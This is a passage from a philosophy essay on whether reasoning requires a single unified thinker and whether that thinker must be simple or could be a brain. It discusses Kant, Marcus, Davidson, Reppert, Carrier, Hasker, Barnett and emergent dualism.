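Here too, it isn't enough for one being to have all the parts of a thought. Someone who thinks of wolves, then of eating, then of lambs hasn't yet thought that wolves eat lambs, since the thought that lambs eat wolves has the same three parts. More importantly, Ewing's conclusion has two requirements. Some being must have all the thoughts together when it draws the conclusion, and that being must have been there from the start. His phrase about memory allows a being to meet the first requirement without the second, if it could have the memories without having been there.

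Kant's condition in the *Critique of Pure Reason* is closer to the first demand. He wrote that it must be possible for "I think" to accompany all my representations, meaning mental states that present something to me. My thoughts have a unity because one "I" could claim them all, and he called this the unity of apperception. For Kant, Ana must be able to think "I think that the shop is shut", even if she never does, because a state that she could never claim in this way couldn't serve her as a premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's View of the Mind and Consciousness of Self* discusses his example of counting. If I forget that I have been adding units one after another, I will never know that I am producing a total.

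Patricia Kitcher, in *Arguing for Apperception*, reads Kant as starting from the fact that human beings can know the reasons for their judgements, rather than from the assumption that there is a self to which our thoughts must belong. An ox can tell its stall from others because the stall has a door, but a person can also recognise the door as the basis for telling them apart. For one thought to be my basis for another, I need to have them together. On this reading, Kant then asked what having them together requires.

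According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant held that someone's experiences must have a single common subject whose consciousness of them is unified, but that nothing follows about what the mind is made of, whether it is material, or whether it remains the same thing over time. (Many of Ewing's successors make the further claim that the thinker can have no parts.) Kant also suggested why the demand for one subject is so compelling. To imagine a thinker, I have to put myself in his place, and although a thought might be spread over many subjects, the "I" can't be. This fits Reppert's example, where we imagine being Dennis, then Bill, then Reppert, and never find the whole argument. That shows that none of the three has inferred anything. It is weaker evidence about the three together, though groups have their own difficulties, since a group's majority judgements can be inconsistent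 even when each member's are consistent.

### What only the believer has to conclude

Marcus argues for the single thinker without relying on our imagining ourselves into anyone's position. Suppose Ana believes that the shop shuts on Mondays and that today is Monday, but not that the shop is shut. She has missed something. If she believes only the first premise and Ben believes only the second, neither has missed anything. Likewise, if Ana believes both that the shop is shut and that it is open, she contradicts herself, but if Ben holds one of these beliefs and Ana the other, they merely disagree. The rule that we must accept what follows from our beliefs applies to whoever has the beliefs. So anyone who follows it, or criticises others for breaking it, already has the idea of a single subject.

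Marcus draws a stronger conclusion, that beliefs belong together in one mind because the believer can be conscious of them all as hers. His argument uses Lewis Carroll's story about Achilles and the Tortoise. The Tortoise accepts *p* and accepts that *p* implies *q*, but still won't accept *q*. Achilles keeps adding premises, but no number of premises makes an inference. Nor would it help to give the Tortoise a mechanism that made him believe *q* as soon as his notebook contained the right entries, because the belief would then just be something that happened to him. To infer *q*, he has to believe it because he understands that it follows. Marcus thinks this requires him to speak from his premises rather than just know about them from outside. Someone might learn from his own bad behaviour towards his brother that he thinks his brother is a loser. As long as it doesn't *seem true* to him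 that his brother is a loser, he can't reason from that belief, even though it is his.

Marcus argues against Tyler Burge, who explains the unity of a mind by its dispositions. When Ana decides that one of her own beliefs is unreasonable, this immediately disposes her to change it. When she decides that one of Ben's beliefs is unreasonable, she might argue with him, but her judgment alone doesn't change his belief. On Burge's account, beliefs belong to one mind when dispositions of this kind link them. Marcus accepts this difference but thinks Burge has the explanation backwards. A demon could implant dispositions that mimic good reasoning in a creature that understands nothing. Any mechanism could also break down, but Marcus thinks it is strictly impossible to see clearly that *p* and that *p* implies *q*, hold the two thoughts together, and not believe *q*.

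The impossibility may be real without counting against Burge. Marcus points out that if someone said that it will rain and that rain makes the ground wet, but that she wasn't sure whether the ground would be wet, we would have no idea what belief about the ground to ascribe to her. A defender of Burge can reply that if Ana's mechanism broke down, we would likewise stop describing her as holding the two thoughts clearly together. The impossibility would then come from what that description requires, and the mechanism could still fail, just as nobody can win a race without finishing it, though any runner's legs can give way. The demon is a better objection because it suggests that some reliable dispositions are not enough for understanding, but it leaves open whether a richer set of dispositions would be.

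### The loaded gun

These arguments concern beliefs that someone reasons with, but holism about belief would, if true, also cover beliefs that never enter into any reasoning. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in the 1970s that what makes a state the belief it is depends on its place among other beliefs. For example, someone can't wonder whether a gun is loaded, or believe that it is, without believing a great deal else, such as that guns are lasting physical objects and that they can be fired. Davidson thought that there must be a great many of these other beliefs and that they must fit together, but he didn't think there was a particular list that everyone must have.

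We can turn this into an argument about believers:

1. A state counts as the belief that the gun is loaded only alongside many other beliefs that fit with it.
2. Fitting isn't just a matter of what the beliefs are about. They must tend to support one another, lead to one another, and give way when they conflict.
3. Beliefs are related in this way only if they are the same believer's.
4. So every belief belongs to a believer who has many others.

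The first step is plausible. If Ana said that the gun was loaded but denied that it contained anything or could ever go off, we would wonder what she meant by "loaded". Parfit's short-lived replica is arguably not a counterexample, because with a copy of his brain it has all his standing beliefs too, and just doesn't live long enough to use them. We need the second step because the contents of different people's beliefs can fit together. Ben's belief that loaded guns are dangerous fits with Ana's belief that this gun is loaded, but it won't make Ana put the gun down.

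The third step is the difficult one. If a believer is just a system of states that influence one another in these ways, the step is true by definition, and the argument shows that a belief has to be part of a system, which a physicalist has no reason to deny. If a believer is something more than such a system, holism gives us no reason to accept the step. The argument does rule out a solitary belief, which Reppert's example could not do, but the subject it establishes may be little more than such a system. The argument also doesn't require all of one person's beliefs to fit together. As Marcus notes, Davidson accepted that one mind could hold beliefs that couldn't survive being brought together, if a metaphorical wall separated them.

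### Connecting Dennis, Bill and Clara

Suppose we vary Reppert's case by putting a woman named Clara in his place as the person who thinks that Socrates is mortal. Suppose first that Dennis tells her that all men are mortal, Bill tells her that Socrates is a man, and she draws the conclusion. This is an inference, but it does not threaten the one-subject claim, because Clara has come to believe both premises herself.

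A cable like the one that joined Ana's brain to Ben's could replace the conversation. Whenever Dennis and Bill have their thoughts, the cable causes Clara to believe that Socrates is mortal, but she never acquires the premises. She can't say why she believes it, and if Bill decides that Socrates was a dog, she goes on believing it. Her belief is a hunch with an odd cause. Perhaps it isn't an inference because the premises aren't Clara's, or perhaps because the connection is too crude, since crude connections also prevent inferences within a single person. In *The Argument from Reason and the Dual Process Reply*, Dwayne Moore (2022) describes a juror who hears ample evidence that the defendant is innocent, remains undecided, and then believes in his innocence because a horoscope says to see the best in people. The juror had good reasons, but they didn't cause his belief. Many epistemologists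 therefore say that we believe something for a reason only if the reason causes the belief. Even that isn't enough, because the reason might cause the belief in a freakish way. If the evidence had upset the juror so much that he consulted his horoscope, it would have caused his belief without being his reason for it.

An improved cable could let Clara call up Dennis's and Bill's thoughts as easily as her own memories. She would cite both when asked for her reasons, and if Bill changed his mind, she would drop the conclusion. If she met an immortal man, the generalisation in Dennis's head would be given up. She would not ask whether Dennis is a reliable source, just as she doesn't ask this about herself. It would then be natural to say that Clara believes the premises, although some of the states that make this true are in other people's skulls. If the cable also worked equally well in every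 direction and carried the rest of their beliefs and plans, it would be hard to see why we should still count three reasoners. There might still be three separate streams of sights and pains, in which case one reasoner would be spread over three subjects of experience.

A defender of the one-subject claim can accept all of this, because every version contains an inference only if one subject has the premises. But we only improved the connections from one version to the next, and once they were good enough for inference, it had also become reasonable to speak of one thinker. This suggests that having a single thinker isn't a further condition beyond having the right causal connections.

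Marcus would object that the improved version assumes what it is supposed to explain. Saying that Clara *cites her reasons* and *drops the conclusion* when a premise is given up already describes a unified, self-conscious mind, and he holds that we must explain reasoning and the unity of the mind together or not at all. He may be right that we can't say what "the right way" is without using such words. Even so, the engineers would only have had to add more cable to produce the improved version. A dualist could reply that the cable merely allowed one soul to use three brains, and nothing in the story refutes this. But the cable can be improved in very small steps, so a dualist who thinks the thinker is a further thing, beyond the brains and the cable, has to say either that three thinkers become one at some exact step or that they never do, however well the cable works.

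### Carrier's reply to Reppert

In his 2003 book, Victor Reppert listed, among the conditions for trusting reason, that the same individual must entertain the premises and then draw the conclusion. Richard Carrier, an American writer and naturalist, partly agrees in *Critical Review of Victor Reppert's Defense of the Argument from Reason* (Internet Infidels, 2004). He argues that although no single logic gate in a computer performs every step of a computation, the same complex of circuits takes the input and produces the output. Similarly, different parts of the brain do different jobs, but one brain receives the premises and delivers the conclusion.

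Reppert had also argued that we can't divide a complex awareness among parts if no part is aware of the whole. Carrier compares this to saying that we can't divide digestion among organs if no organ can digest a meal alone. The comparison is a good reply to the claim that a thinker can't have parts, but it fails as a reply to the one-subject claim and may even help Reppert. A stomach in Dennis and an intestine in Bill don't digest anything together. The organs have to belong to one animal, or at least be connected as one animal's organs are. Carrier doesn't need to deny this, because he thinks the connected parts of one brain are the single individual Reppert asked for.

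Carrier is more radical about consciousness. He thinks the feeling of being a single self is a model that the brain constructs of its own activity, real in the way that colours are real. He also thinks reasoning doesn't require this feeling, since a mindless computer can follow any logical procedure that we can. Reppert would deny that such a machine infers anything, and so would Marcus, who excludes systems that merely imitate conversation from the kind of reasoning he is discussing. Carrier also cites evidence that people become aware of a decision, such as to raise a hand, a few hundred milliseconds after the brain has made it. But deciding to raise a hand isn't drawing a conclusion. Even if awareness of an inference always came late, this would show only that the awareness doesn't produce the inference, not that the premises could have belonged to different thinkers.

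### Elastic balls

The Third Paralogism is the argument that the soul must remain one and the same thing because it is conscious of itself as the same at different times. In discussing it, Kant noted that when an elastic ball strikes an identical one head-on, it can pass on all its motion. He asked us to imagine a series of substances that pass on their mental states, and their consciousness of those states, in the same way. The last one would be conscious of all the earlier states as its own, although it had not existed when they began.

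Reppert's syllogism can be passed along such a series. The first substance thinks that all men are mortal and passes this on. The second receives it, adds that Socrates is a man, and passes on both. Unlike Reppert in his own example, the third then has both premises. It recognises that Socrates must be mortal, seems to remember having thought it all through, and could attach "I think" to each step. It is hard to say why this isn't an inference. If it is one, Ewing was wrong to require literally the same entity from beginning to end.

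The first of Ewing's two demands survives, since the third substance has all the thoughts together at the end. So the elastic balls show that the one subject needn't be old, but they are no counterexample to the one-subject claim. Ewing could still insist that the final step, in which someone grasps the premises and sees that the conclusion follows, takes some time, and that one being must last through it. How long that step takes depends on how we reason. Carrier thinks that we see a simple syllogism all at once, much as we see the colour and shape of a stop sign together, and that we go step by step only when we move from one syllogism to the next. If that is right, a thinker might have to last only a moment.

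Moreland adds an argument from responsibility. We hold people responsible for their reasoning, nobody is responsible for what someone else did, and so the person who reaches the conclusion must be the one who went through the steps. But an accountant who takes over half-finished books is answerable for the total she signs, even though a colleague added up the earlier columns. Similarly, the third substance accepts the premises now, and we can criticise it for accepting them on poor grounds, whoever accepted them first. Moreland also thinks that a naturalist can't allow for an enduring thinker, because a thing made of parts becomes a different aggregate whenever it gains or loses one. This assumes that a living body is just the aggregate of its current parts. Most people think that an animal survives gaining new parts when it eats, and if so, a living thinker could probably persist through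 an inference.

### Taliaferro's enduring person

Charles Taliaferro defends an enduring thinker more directly. *The Argument from Reason Revisited* (2025) starts from Plato's *Phaedo*, in which Socrates complains that his bones and sinews don't explain why he is sitting in prison. He says he is there because the Athenians condemned him and he thought it best to stay. Taliaferro takes the same view of reasoning. If someone works out that 6 equals 1 + 2 + 3, and therefore says that 6 is the smallest perfect number (a number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors), they say it because of that reasoning. He compares an explanation that leaves the reasoning out to *Hamlet* without the Prince, because it omits the central part.

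This is a problem for physicalists who think that reasons have no effect, but it bears on whether an inference needs a single thinker only if we add two further claims. Taliaferro holds that thinking is an activity that a subject carries out, and that the subject is a substance that endures, so that "I" remain the same while my body changes. He doesn't derive either claim from the unity of inference. He relies on what seems evident in experience, and he rejects as counter-intuitive the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's view that "I" doesn't refer to a self. Kant's elastic balls are a problem for the second claim, because the last substance in the series would find it just as evident that it had endured, and it would be mistaken. Taliaferro could still be right that he has endured, but he can't know it from his experience of reasoning.

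Peter van Inwagen, an American metaphysician, objects that principles of logic are abstract and can't make anything happen. Taliaferro agrees, but replies that things can happen because a person *grasps* what follows from what. This reply requires someone who grasps the premises and the conclusion together, but Clara does that at the improved end of the cable, and the third substance does it at the end of the series.

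Some sympathisers with the argument from reason don't rest their case on the unity of the thinker either. In *Microphysicalism and Rationality* (2020), Matthew Van Dyk argues that several versions by Reppert and his fellow dualist William Hasker, including the one from unity of consciousness, are incomplete at best. He then defends a version about how a logical relation between propositions could help cause a belief. That problem would arise even if everyone agreed that Dennis, Bill and Reppert needed to be one person.

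## Does a single thinker have to be something other than a brain?

Once the improved cable let Clara use Dennis's and Bill's thoughts as her own, it became natural to speak of one reasoner made up of three brains. Defenders of the simplicity claim say such a reasoner is impossible, because nothing with parts can think. Their arguments usually begin, like Reppert's divided inference, with a thought whose parts belong to different things.

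### The mill, the verse and the twelve men

In his *Monadology* (1714), Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz asked readers to imagine a machine whose structure let it think and perceive, enlarged until they could walk into it like a mill. Inside, they would find parts pushing one another, but nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that we should look for perception in a simple substance, which has no parts, and not in a machine.

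William Hasker, who defends a modern version of the argument, thinks that many readers have missed the point of this passage. In his chapter of Koons and Bealer's *The Waning of Materialism* (2010), he writes that the problem would remain if we replaced the old-fashioned machinery with transistors or neurons. A visitor would still find only a large number of parts, none of which has the perception.

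But Carrier's point about digestion applies to real mills too. No single wheel or stone makes flour, yet a visitor who understands how they work together can see that the mill does. So Leibniz has to claim not only that no part of the machine perceives, but that someone who understood how all the parts worked together still couldn't see why the machine perceived anything. Many people find this plausible, but it doesn't obviously depend on the number of parts. If we could enlarge a simple substance and walk inside, we would find even less there to explain a perception.

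Kant set out a more explicit argument in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, in a chapter on fallacious inferences he called paralogisms. He considered this one, the Second Paralogism, the "Achilles" of all such arguments about the soul, meaning the strongest, though he rejected it. According to the argument, whatever a composite thing does is the combined action of its parts. This works for movement, since a body moves when its parts move. But if a composite thing had a thought, each part would have a part of the thought, and only all of them together would have the whole. The words of a verse, divided among different beings, never make up a whole verse, so on this argument a thinker must be a single thing without parts.

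The American psychologist and philosopher William James gave the best-known version of the example in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He imagined telling each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence. Whether the men stood in a row or were packed together, and however hard each thought of his word, there would be no consciousness of the whole sentence anywhere. James thought that people who expect separate ideas to add up to a combined one are like someone who thinks that a² + b² equals (a + b)². Whatever knows *a* in the combined idea also knows *b*, which isn't true of the separate ideas. He added that if a hundred feelings produced a feeling of the whole group, that would be a hundred-and-first feeling and a completely new fact.

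James attacked the theory that our mental states consist of smaller mental states. A physicalist can agree with him, because she doesn't think that neurons have thoughts. James suggested that a whole brain process might correspond directly to a whole feeling, with no smaller feelings in between. He said this would explain why cutting certain nerve pathways separates the words a man hears from the rest of his ideas. If little bits of feeling fused by themselves, it's hard to see why a cut in the brain would stop them. James left it undecided whether there is also a soul on which the brain acts.

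He also gave a reason to doubt that each part of a thinking thing would have part of the thought. Leibniz had argued that to hear the roar of the sea we must hear every wave a little, since a hundred thousand nothings can't add up to something. James called this the fallacy of division. If a pound weight tips a balance, it doesn't follow that an ounce alone tips it slightly. The ounce alone doesn't tip it at all, though it contributes when the other fifteen are there. Similarly, a brain might have a thought even if no part of it has part of the thought.

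### Kant's reply

According to Kant, the whole argument depends on the claim that many representations can form a single thought only if they are in an absolutely single subject. He denied that we can prove this by analysing the concept of a thought. The unity of a complex thought is collective, and as far as the concept goes, it might come from several substances acting together, as the motion of a body comes from the motion of its parts. Experience can't prove the claim either, because we never learn from experience that something is necessary.

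On his account, the conclusion seems compelling because we imagine every thinker as an indivisible "I". But Kant argued that the thought "I" is simple because it has almost no content. It picks out something that thinks without describing it. The simplicity of the thought therefore doesn't show that the thinker is simple, just as a city can have districts even though the dot marking it on a map has none.

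Kannisto (2017), in *Why There Can Be No Future Achilles*, argues that Kant found the same error in every argument of this kind, including any that philosophers might invent later. The error is to mistake the way we must think of ourselves for a fact about an existing object. Kannisto formalises the related argument that the thinker is a substance, whose premises are that what we can think of only as a subject can exist only as a subject, and that we can think of a thinking being only as a subject. Both premises are true on this reading, but they imply only □(¬E ∨ S), which means that, necessarily, either the thinking being does not exist (¬E) or we think of it as a subject (S). Ana does exist, but we would still have to find the properties of a soul in Ana herself, not just in the way she has to think of herself.

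This identifies a gap in the proof but doesn't show that a composite thing could think. Reppert suggests that Kant thought the argument succeeded against materialism and failed only as a proof of a simple soul. This seems too generous to the argument, since both conclusions depend on the step Kant rejected. Kant did say that the thinking subject isn't corporeal, but he meant that we never encounter it as an object in space. He added that whatever underlies the appearance of matter might itself be simple and think, so that even proving the soul is simple wouldn't distinguish it from what underlies matter. Most physicalists wouldn't accept this part of his reply, because it depends on his view that matter in space is only an appearance.

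### Hasker's eight steps

In the 1990s, Hasker (1995), in *Concerning the Unity of Consciousness*, complained that philosophers had neglected the argument from unity, which he considered a serious and perhaps insuperable obstacle to materialism. His 2010 version, which he adapted from a summary by Paul Draper, has eight steps. If we apply it to Ana looking at the shops in her street, it runs as follows:

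1. Ana is aware of her visual field as a unity. A single subject experiences its various parts at the same time.
2. Only something that functions as a whole, and not as a system of parts, could do this.
3. So the subject functions as a whole.
4. Ana's brain and body are nothing more than collections of physical parts, organised in a certain way.
5. So they can't function as a whole.
6. So the subject is neither her brain nor her body.
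7. If so, the subject is a non-physical mind, or has one as a part. Such a mind could function as a whole, even if it took up space.
8. So the subject is a soul, or has a soul as a part.

In step 1, Hasker claims only that at any moment a person has a field of experience with a large amount of varied material in it. He allows that people may be surprisingly disunified in other ways.

To support step 2, he points out that the view down a street contains far more information than a single neuron can encode. If each of many neurons represents a little of it, he asks, who or what is aware of the whole? In his 1999 book *The Emergent Self*, he states the principle behind this question, that a person's being aware of something complex can't consist in the person's parts being aware of parts of it. A physicalist can accept this, because she thinks Ana's awareness consists in what many unaware parts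 do together.

Hasker expects materialists to reject step 4. Doing so would commit them to holism, the view that some physical wholes are more than organised collections of parts. He doubts that many would accept holism, though he thinks Peter van Inwagen, a materialist who also relies on the thinker's unity, already has. Before deciding about holism, we need to know what it is to function as a whole.

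A neuroscientist asked this in a comment on Reppert's blog, and wondered whether a nutcracker or the brakes of a car function as a whole. If functioning as a whole means doing something that none of the parts does alone, then a nutcracker functions as a whole, since neither lever cracks a nut by itself. Step 2 is plausible in this sense, but step 5 doesn't follow from step 4, because a collection of organised parts can do what no part does alone. If functioning as a whole instead means functioning in a way that doesn't depend on parts and their relations, then step 5 follows. But step 2 then means that nothing whose functioning depends on its parts could see a whole street, which is the conclusion the argument was meant to establish.

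### Two bits in separate modules

Hasker might say that the nutcracker is too easy a case, because each lever supplies some of the force, whereas what matters for thought is information. But a system can have information even if its parts have no shares of it, as a small example shows. Suppose a device tosses a fair coin for each of two modules, and each module stores its result as a 0 or a 1. There are four equally likely cases.

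| Left module | Right module | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | yes |

Before an engineer opens either module, she should put the chance of a match at one half. If she opens only the left module and finds a 1, the chance is still one half, because the right module is just as likely to hold a 0 as a 1. The same is true if she opens only the right module. If she opens both, she knows whether they match. In the notation of information theory, with L and R for the two stored values and M for whether they match, I(L; M) = 0 and I(R; M) = 0, but I(L, R; M) = 1 bit. So Leibniz's claim that nothings cannot add up to something is false for information.

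Neither module carries any information about whether their values match, and as they stand the match has no effect on anything. If we wire both to a lamp that lights only when they hold the same value, the device responds to the match.

A dualist has a good answer to this. Reppert compares a physical whole to a brick wall. If someone tells me where all the bricks are, I can work out that there is a wall, even if they never mention a wall. In the same way, anyone who knows what is in the two modules can work out that they match, because the match is only the parts in relation to one another. The lamp doesn't bring everything together in one subject either, since it's only a third part, and a single lamp couldn't register everything Ana sees in her street. Reppert thinks the unity of consciousness is different, because we could add up all of a person's physical states and still be describing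 a zombie with no experience.

The physicalist should accept nearly all of this answer. She never claimed that organisation was more than parts in relation, and on her view Ana's awareness follows from facts about parts in relation, as the wall follows from the positions of the bricks. The answer is an objection to her only if awareness doesn't follow from such facts. The possibility of zombies would show that it doesn't, but that possibility has no special connection with unity. If zombies are possible, a single dull ache is just as hard to explain as a view of a busy street. The dualist is now relying on a general doubt about whether physical facts can guarantee consciousness, and the number of parts in a brain no longer matters to the argument. That doubt is still serious, and the physicalist hasn't said why a brain is aware of anything when the device with the lamp isn't.

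Hasker makes a similar distinction when he discusses what neuroscientists call the binding problem. One version is the problem of explaining how the brain combines the colour red and the shape of a square, which it represents in different places, into the perception of a red square. He considers this an engineering problem that will have an engineering solution, but he denies that any such solution could explain how a unified conscious state can be a state of a complex structure. He may be right about consciousness. But if engineers can explain how Ana's brain comes to represent the red and the square together and use them together, they will have explained representational unity and access unity. Of the three kinds of unity, only phenomenal unity would still be in dispute.

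An experience's being unified is also different from its having no parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes phenomenal unity from unity as singularity, which a state has when no other conscious states are parts of it, and suggests that Descartes's argument relied on singularity. Tim Bayne holds that experiences are unified when they are all parts of one encompassing experience. If he is right, Ana's view of the street is unified and has parts, so we can't infer from its unity that she has none.

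Bayne's view has critics. One philosopher reports that, however hard he tries, he can't find an experience that includes all the others. Others point out that, on some theories of parts and wholes, any two things make up a further thing. There would then be an object made up of Ana's smelling bread and Ben's hearing a bus, though nobody has those experiences together. Bayne therefore has to say which wholes count, and for this he relies on our intuitive grasp of a single field of experience. Even if Ana has just one experience at a time, with no experiences as parts, she may still have parts herself. A country has counties as parts, but its being at war doesn't consist of its counties' being at war.

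### Barnett's pairs of people

David Barnett, another contributor to Koons and Bealer's collection, argues for the simplicity claim from a plainer observation. If Ana and Ben each pinch an arm, each feels a pain, but the pair feels nothing. Barnett thinks no pair of people could be conscious. He quotes a similar remark by the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm that if you want the weather to be colder and I want it to be warmer, the pair of us wants nothing.

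Barnett considers several explanations for why pairs can't be conscious. A pair may have too few parts, parts of the wrong kind, or parts that don't stand in the right relations. Or a conscious being may have to be a structure, whereas a pair is a mere collection, which exists as long as its members do. A clay bowl is a structure, because if we scattered its atoms across the universe, the collection of atoms would still exist but the bowl wouldn't. Barnett himself thinks pairs can't be conscious because they aren't simple, meaning that they have parts, and he argues for this by eliminating the other explanations.

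Barnett thinks a larger group of people is no more likely to be conscious than a pair. If everyone on Earth were in agony, it would be absurd to suppose the population as a whole was in bliss. To test whether the relations between the parts matter, he imagines that scientists shrink two people and train them to do the jobs of the two halves of Paul McCartney's brain. When someone pinches McCartney's arm, the two people exchange signals and his mouth says, "Stop that!" McCartney might survive this, but Barnett finds it absurd that either the pair in his skull or the brain-like structure they form could be conscious. The kind of part doesn't seem to matter either, since a pair of neurons seems no more likely to be conscious than a pair of carrots.

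Several of these features together might still make the difference, so Barnett imagines a healthy brain in which tiny men gradually replace billions of neurons and do the same jobs. He then adapts a story in which surgeons put each of someone's neurons into its own container, miles from the others, with radios to carry the signals between them. On Mondays the neurons rest and people operate the radios for them. He thinks it is absurd that the person could be identical to this scattered system, whether the neurons or the people are operating the radios. Finally, he imagines looking at McCartney's intact body through magic goggles so powerful that it looks like a galaxy of particles. It still seems absurd to him that this galaxy could be tasting French fries. He concludes that conscious beings must be simple and, since we aren't simple physical particles, that materialism is false.

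The American philosopher Ned Block, who invented some of these examples, drew the opposite conclusion from one of them. He imagined that tiny spaceships with alien pilots gradually replace the particles in our bodies, and argued that the resulting system would be conscious, because we already know that systems with brains are conscious. Barnett objects that this assumes we are such systems. But Barnett's goggles aren't neutral evidence either. Through them a bacterium would also look like a galaxy, and it would be hard to believe that the galaxy was alive, even though bacteria are alive and consist of particles. Barnett could reply that biochemists can explain how the behaviour of the particles amounts to life, but nobody has explained how it amounts to tasting anything. That may be true, but then he is relying on Leibniz's claim about the mill, which didn't depend on the number of parts.

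Barnett anticipates the objection that we ordinarily call human bodies conscious without it seeming absurd. He thinks we mean only that the body belongs to a conscious being. We can imagine waking up in McCartney's body, but it makes no sense to imagine one chair swapping bodies with another, because we think of a chair as identical to its body and don't think of people that way. Barnett may well be right about how we think of people. But a court can move to a new building and replace all its judges, and nobody infers that courts are simple. A physicalist who thinks Ana is like a court in this respect can agree with Barnett that she isn't identical to her body.

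Barnett builds an argument from two claims by Hilary Putnam, who proposed functionalism in the 1960s. Putnam held that the nature of a system's parts doesn't matter as long as they play the right roles. He also stipulated that nothing that feels pain can have parts that separately feel pain, because he didn't want a swarm of bees to count as a single sufferer. Barnett takes any system of people, which by Putnam's stipulation isn't conscious, and replaces the people with neurons that play the same roles. If the nature of the parts doesn't matter, the new system isn't conscious either, and so no system is.

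The inference is valid, so a functionalist has to give something up, most obviously the stipulation. She would then have to accept that some very peculiar systems of people could be conscious, over and above the people in them. This counts against her view, though how much depends on how far we trust our intuitions about shrunken people in skulls. Barnett says that there are ways to escape his argument and that he doesn't expect a confident materialist to accept it. He also doesn't explain why having parts would prevent a thing from being conscious, so his preferred explanation is a little thin.

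### Would a simple subject do better?

Spackman (2013) reports that critics of Descartes often say we don't need an immaterial substance to explain mental life. A dualist will reply that we do need one if nothing with parts can have a unified thought. It would be more damaging to dualism if a simple substance didn't explain unified thought either.

The thought that wolves eat lambs has several elements. If a simple thing can have this thought, its state can be complex without the thing having a part for each element, which seems possible. But the elements also have to fit together in the right way, and having them all in one subject isn't enough for that, just as having both premises about Switzerland wasn't enough for Marcus. Having no parts wouldn't have helped him. So the dualist still has to say what relation makes the elements one thought. If she does, the physicalist can ask whether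 elements in a brain could stand in the same relation. If she says instead that the unity is basic and has no explanation, she gives up the advantage that the simple subject was supposed to have.

Hasker himself doesn't accept the traditional simple soul. He thinks Descartes's followers can't explain why the mind depends so closely on the brain, which he considers a much more serious problem than the usual complaint that an immaterial thing couldn't affect a material one. He proposes emergent dualism, on which a working brain generates a mind, somewhat as a magnet generates a magnetic field. The mind is a new individual thing that isn't made of any earlier material, and it acts back on the brain. He says the philosopher Karl Popper held a very similar view. Emergent dualism is a large commitment, because the matter in our brains would have to behave in ways that depart from the ordinary laws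 of physics and serve goals, such as reaching the truth. Hasker thinks other philosophers who believe in strongly emergent mental powers have already accepted most of this commitment, and might as well accept an emergent thing that has those powers.

Frank Dilley accepts Hasker's case against materialism but doubts that this is the right replacement. In *A Critique of Emergent Dualism*, Dilley (2003) asks where in such a field the various experiences come together. The complaint about the brain was that it has no central place where this happens, and a field is spread over a region of space just as a brain is. Hasker concedes that the fields physicists study don't have the kind of unity a mind needs, so the comparison with magnets doesn't help on this point. He could reply that a brain is an assembly of separate cells and a field isn't. But different regions of the field would presumably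 be doing different things when Ana looks at her street. If a thing with different regions can be aware of a whole scene, it's not clear why a thing with different cells can't be.

Dilley's other objections are mostly that Hasker makes the mind too much like matter. According to Hasker, the mind takes up at least as much space as the parts of the brain it interacts with, and it may exchange energy with them. Dilley thinks an outsider with a mental-energy detector could then find out what it is like for Ana to see green, although dualists have usually held that experiences are private. This doesn't follow, since detecting a field needn't involve having the experiences that belong to it. His point about energy is better. If minds exchange energy with brains, physicists should be able to detect the gains and losses, unless something always balances them. Hasker's theory is therefore open to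 scientific evidence in a way that Descartes's isn't, and Dilley notes that there is currently no such evidence for it.

Hasker also argues that a field could divide. He regards this as an advantage, because he thinks split-brain patients have a divided consciousness. But a complete division would raise the same problem as Parfit's two hospitals, since the two resulting people couldn't both be the original one. Hasker admits that his view raises questions about personal identity that don't arise for Descartes.

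Dilley therefore prefers Descartes's dualism, though he admits that the mind's dependence on the brain is its weakest point and says he wishes he could do better. He suggests that a soul and its brain gradually shape each other, so a soul couldn't easily operate a brain very different from its own. On this account, a mature soul has habits of response and a web of beliefs and desires, and it can struggle against itself. This makes the dependence easier to understand, but it also makes the soul look a lot like a system. Someone who gives a soul this much internal organisation can't consistently argue that being organised prevents a brain from thinking.

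Brandon Rickabaugh, who wrote a book defending substance dualism with J. P. Moreland, raises a related objection to emergent dualism. According to Closer To Truth's *Hasker's Unified Experience, Conscious Self, Causal Mind Requires a Brain-Generated Nonphysical Substance*, he argues that if a brain's many parts can't jointly have a unified experience, it is just as unclear how they could jointly generate a unified subject. Hasker can reply that causes needn't resemble their effects. James allowed that a hundred feelings might, by some curious law, be the signal for a hundred-and-first, and a hundred neurons might similarly be the signal for a mind. But such a law would help a materialist nearly as much. She could say that when neurons work together in a certain way, the law gives the brain itself a unified experience, without producing a new thing to have it. Hasker would insist that a brain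 can't have such an experience, but he would then have to defend step 2 again.

### Beliefs that aren't in view

Hasker's first step describes a conscious visual field, and Barnett's pairs don't feel anything. Neither bears much on the standing belief about Mondays that Ana has while she is asleep. That belief isn't in any field of experience, and nobody is aware of the whole. Hasker's eight steps therefore don't rule out that the belief is a state of a brain with any number of parts.

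James would have agreed, because he rejected unconscious mental states altogether. One case people cited in favour of them was a familiar door. Someone who opens it every day never reaches for the wrong side, but may have to think before saying which way it opens. They inferred that a mass of unconscious ideas must be guiding the hand. James replied that learning changes the brain so that it tends to produce the right action, and the conscious idea too when the occasion arises. He described this tendency as an arrangement of molecules in certain parts of the brain. On his view, what we call Ana's belief about Mondays would be just such an arrangement for most of the week. Although James devised the example of the twelve men, he saw no difficulty in this arrangement having parts.

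A dualist could return to the divided verse, which concerns thoughts in general and doesn't mention consciousness. Ana's belief involves a shop, shutting and Mondays, and if these elements are in different places in her brain, one might ask which part has the belief. But the two modules show that a system can hold information even when neither part holds any of it. Alvin Plantinga's doubt that neural events could be about anything is a different objection, which would apply even if a single neuron stored everything. Barnett's observation is also weaker for beliefs. It is absurd to say that a company has a headache, but people often say that a company believes its rival is about to fail, and although they may not mean it literally, it doesn't sound absurd.

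When the milk runs out and Ana puts her two premises together, she may be conscious of both at once, and Hasker could apply his argument to that moment as easily as to a view of the street. If it succeeded there, he could add that the Ana who consciously draws the conclusion is the same Ana who went on believing the premises in her sleep, so the sleeping believer is also a soul. But this follows only if the subject is nothing but a soul, and Hasker concludes only that it either is a soul or has one as a part. A person with both a soul and a brain could be conscious by means of her soul and store her beliefs in her brain, just as she walks with her legs and digests with her stomach. The believer would then have parts, even if Hasker were right about consciousness.

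## How do functionalist theories define a believer?

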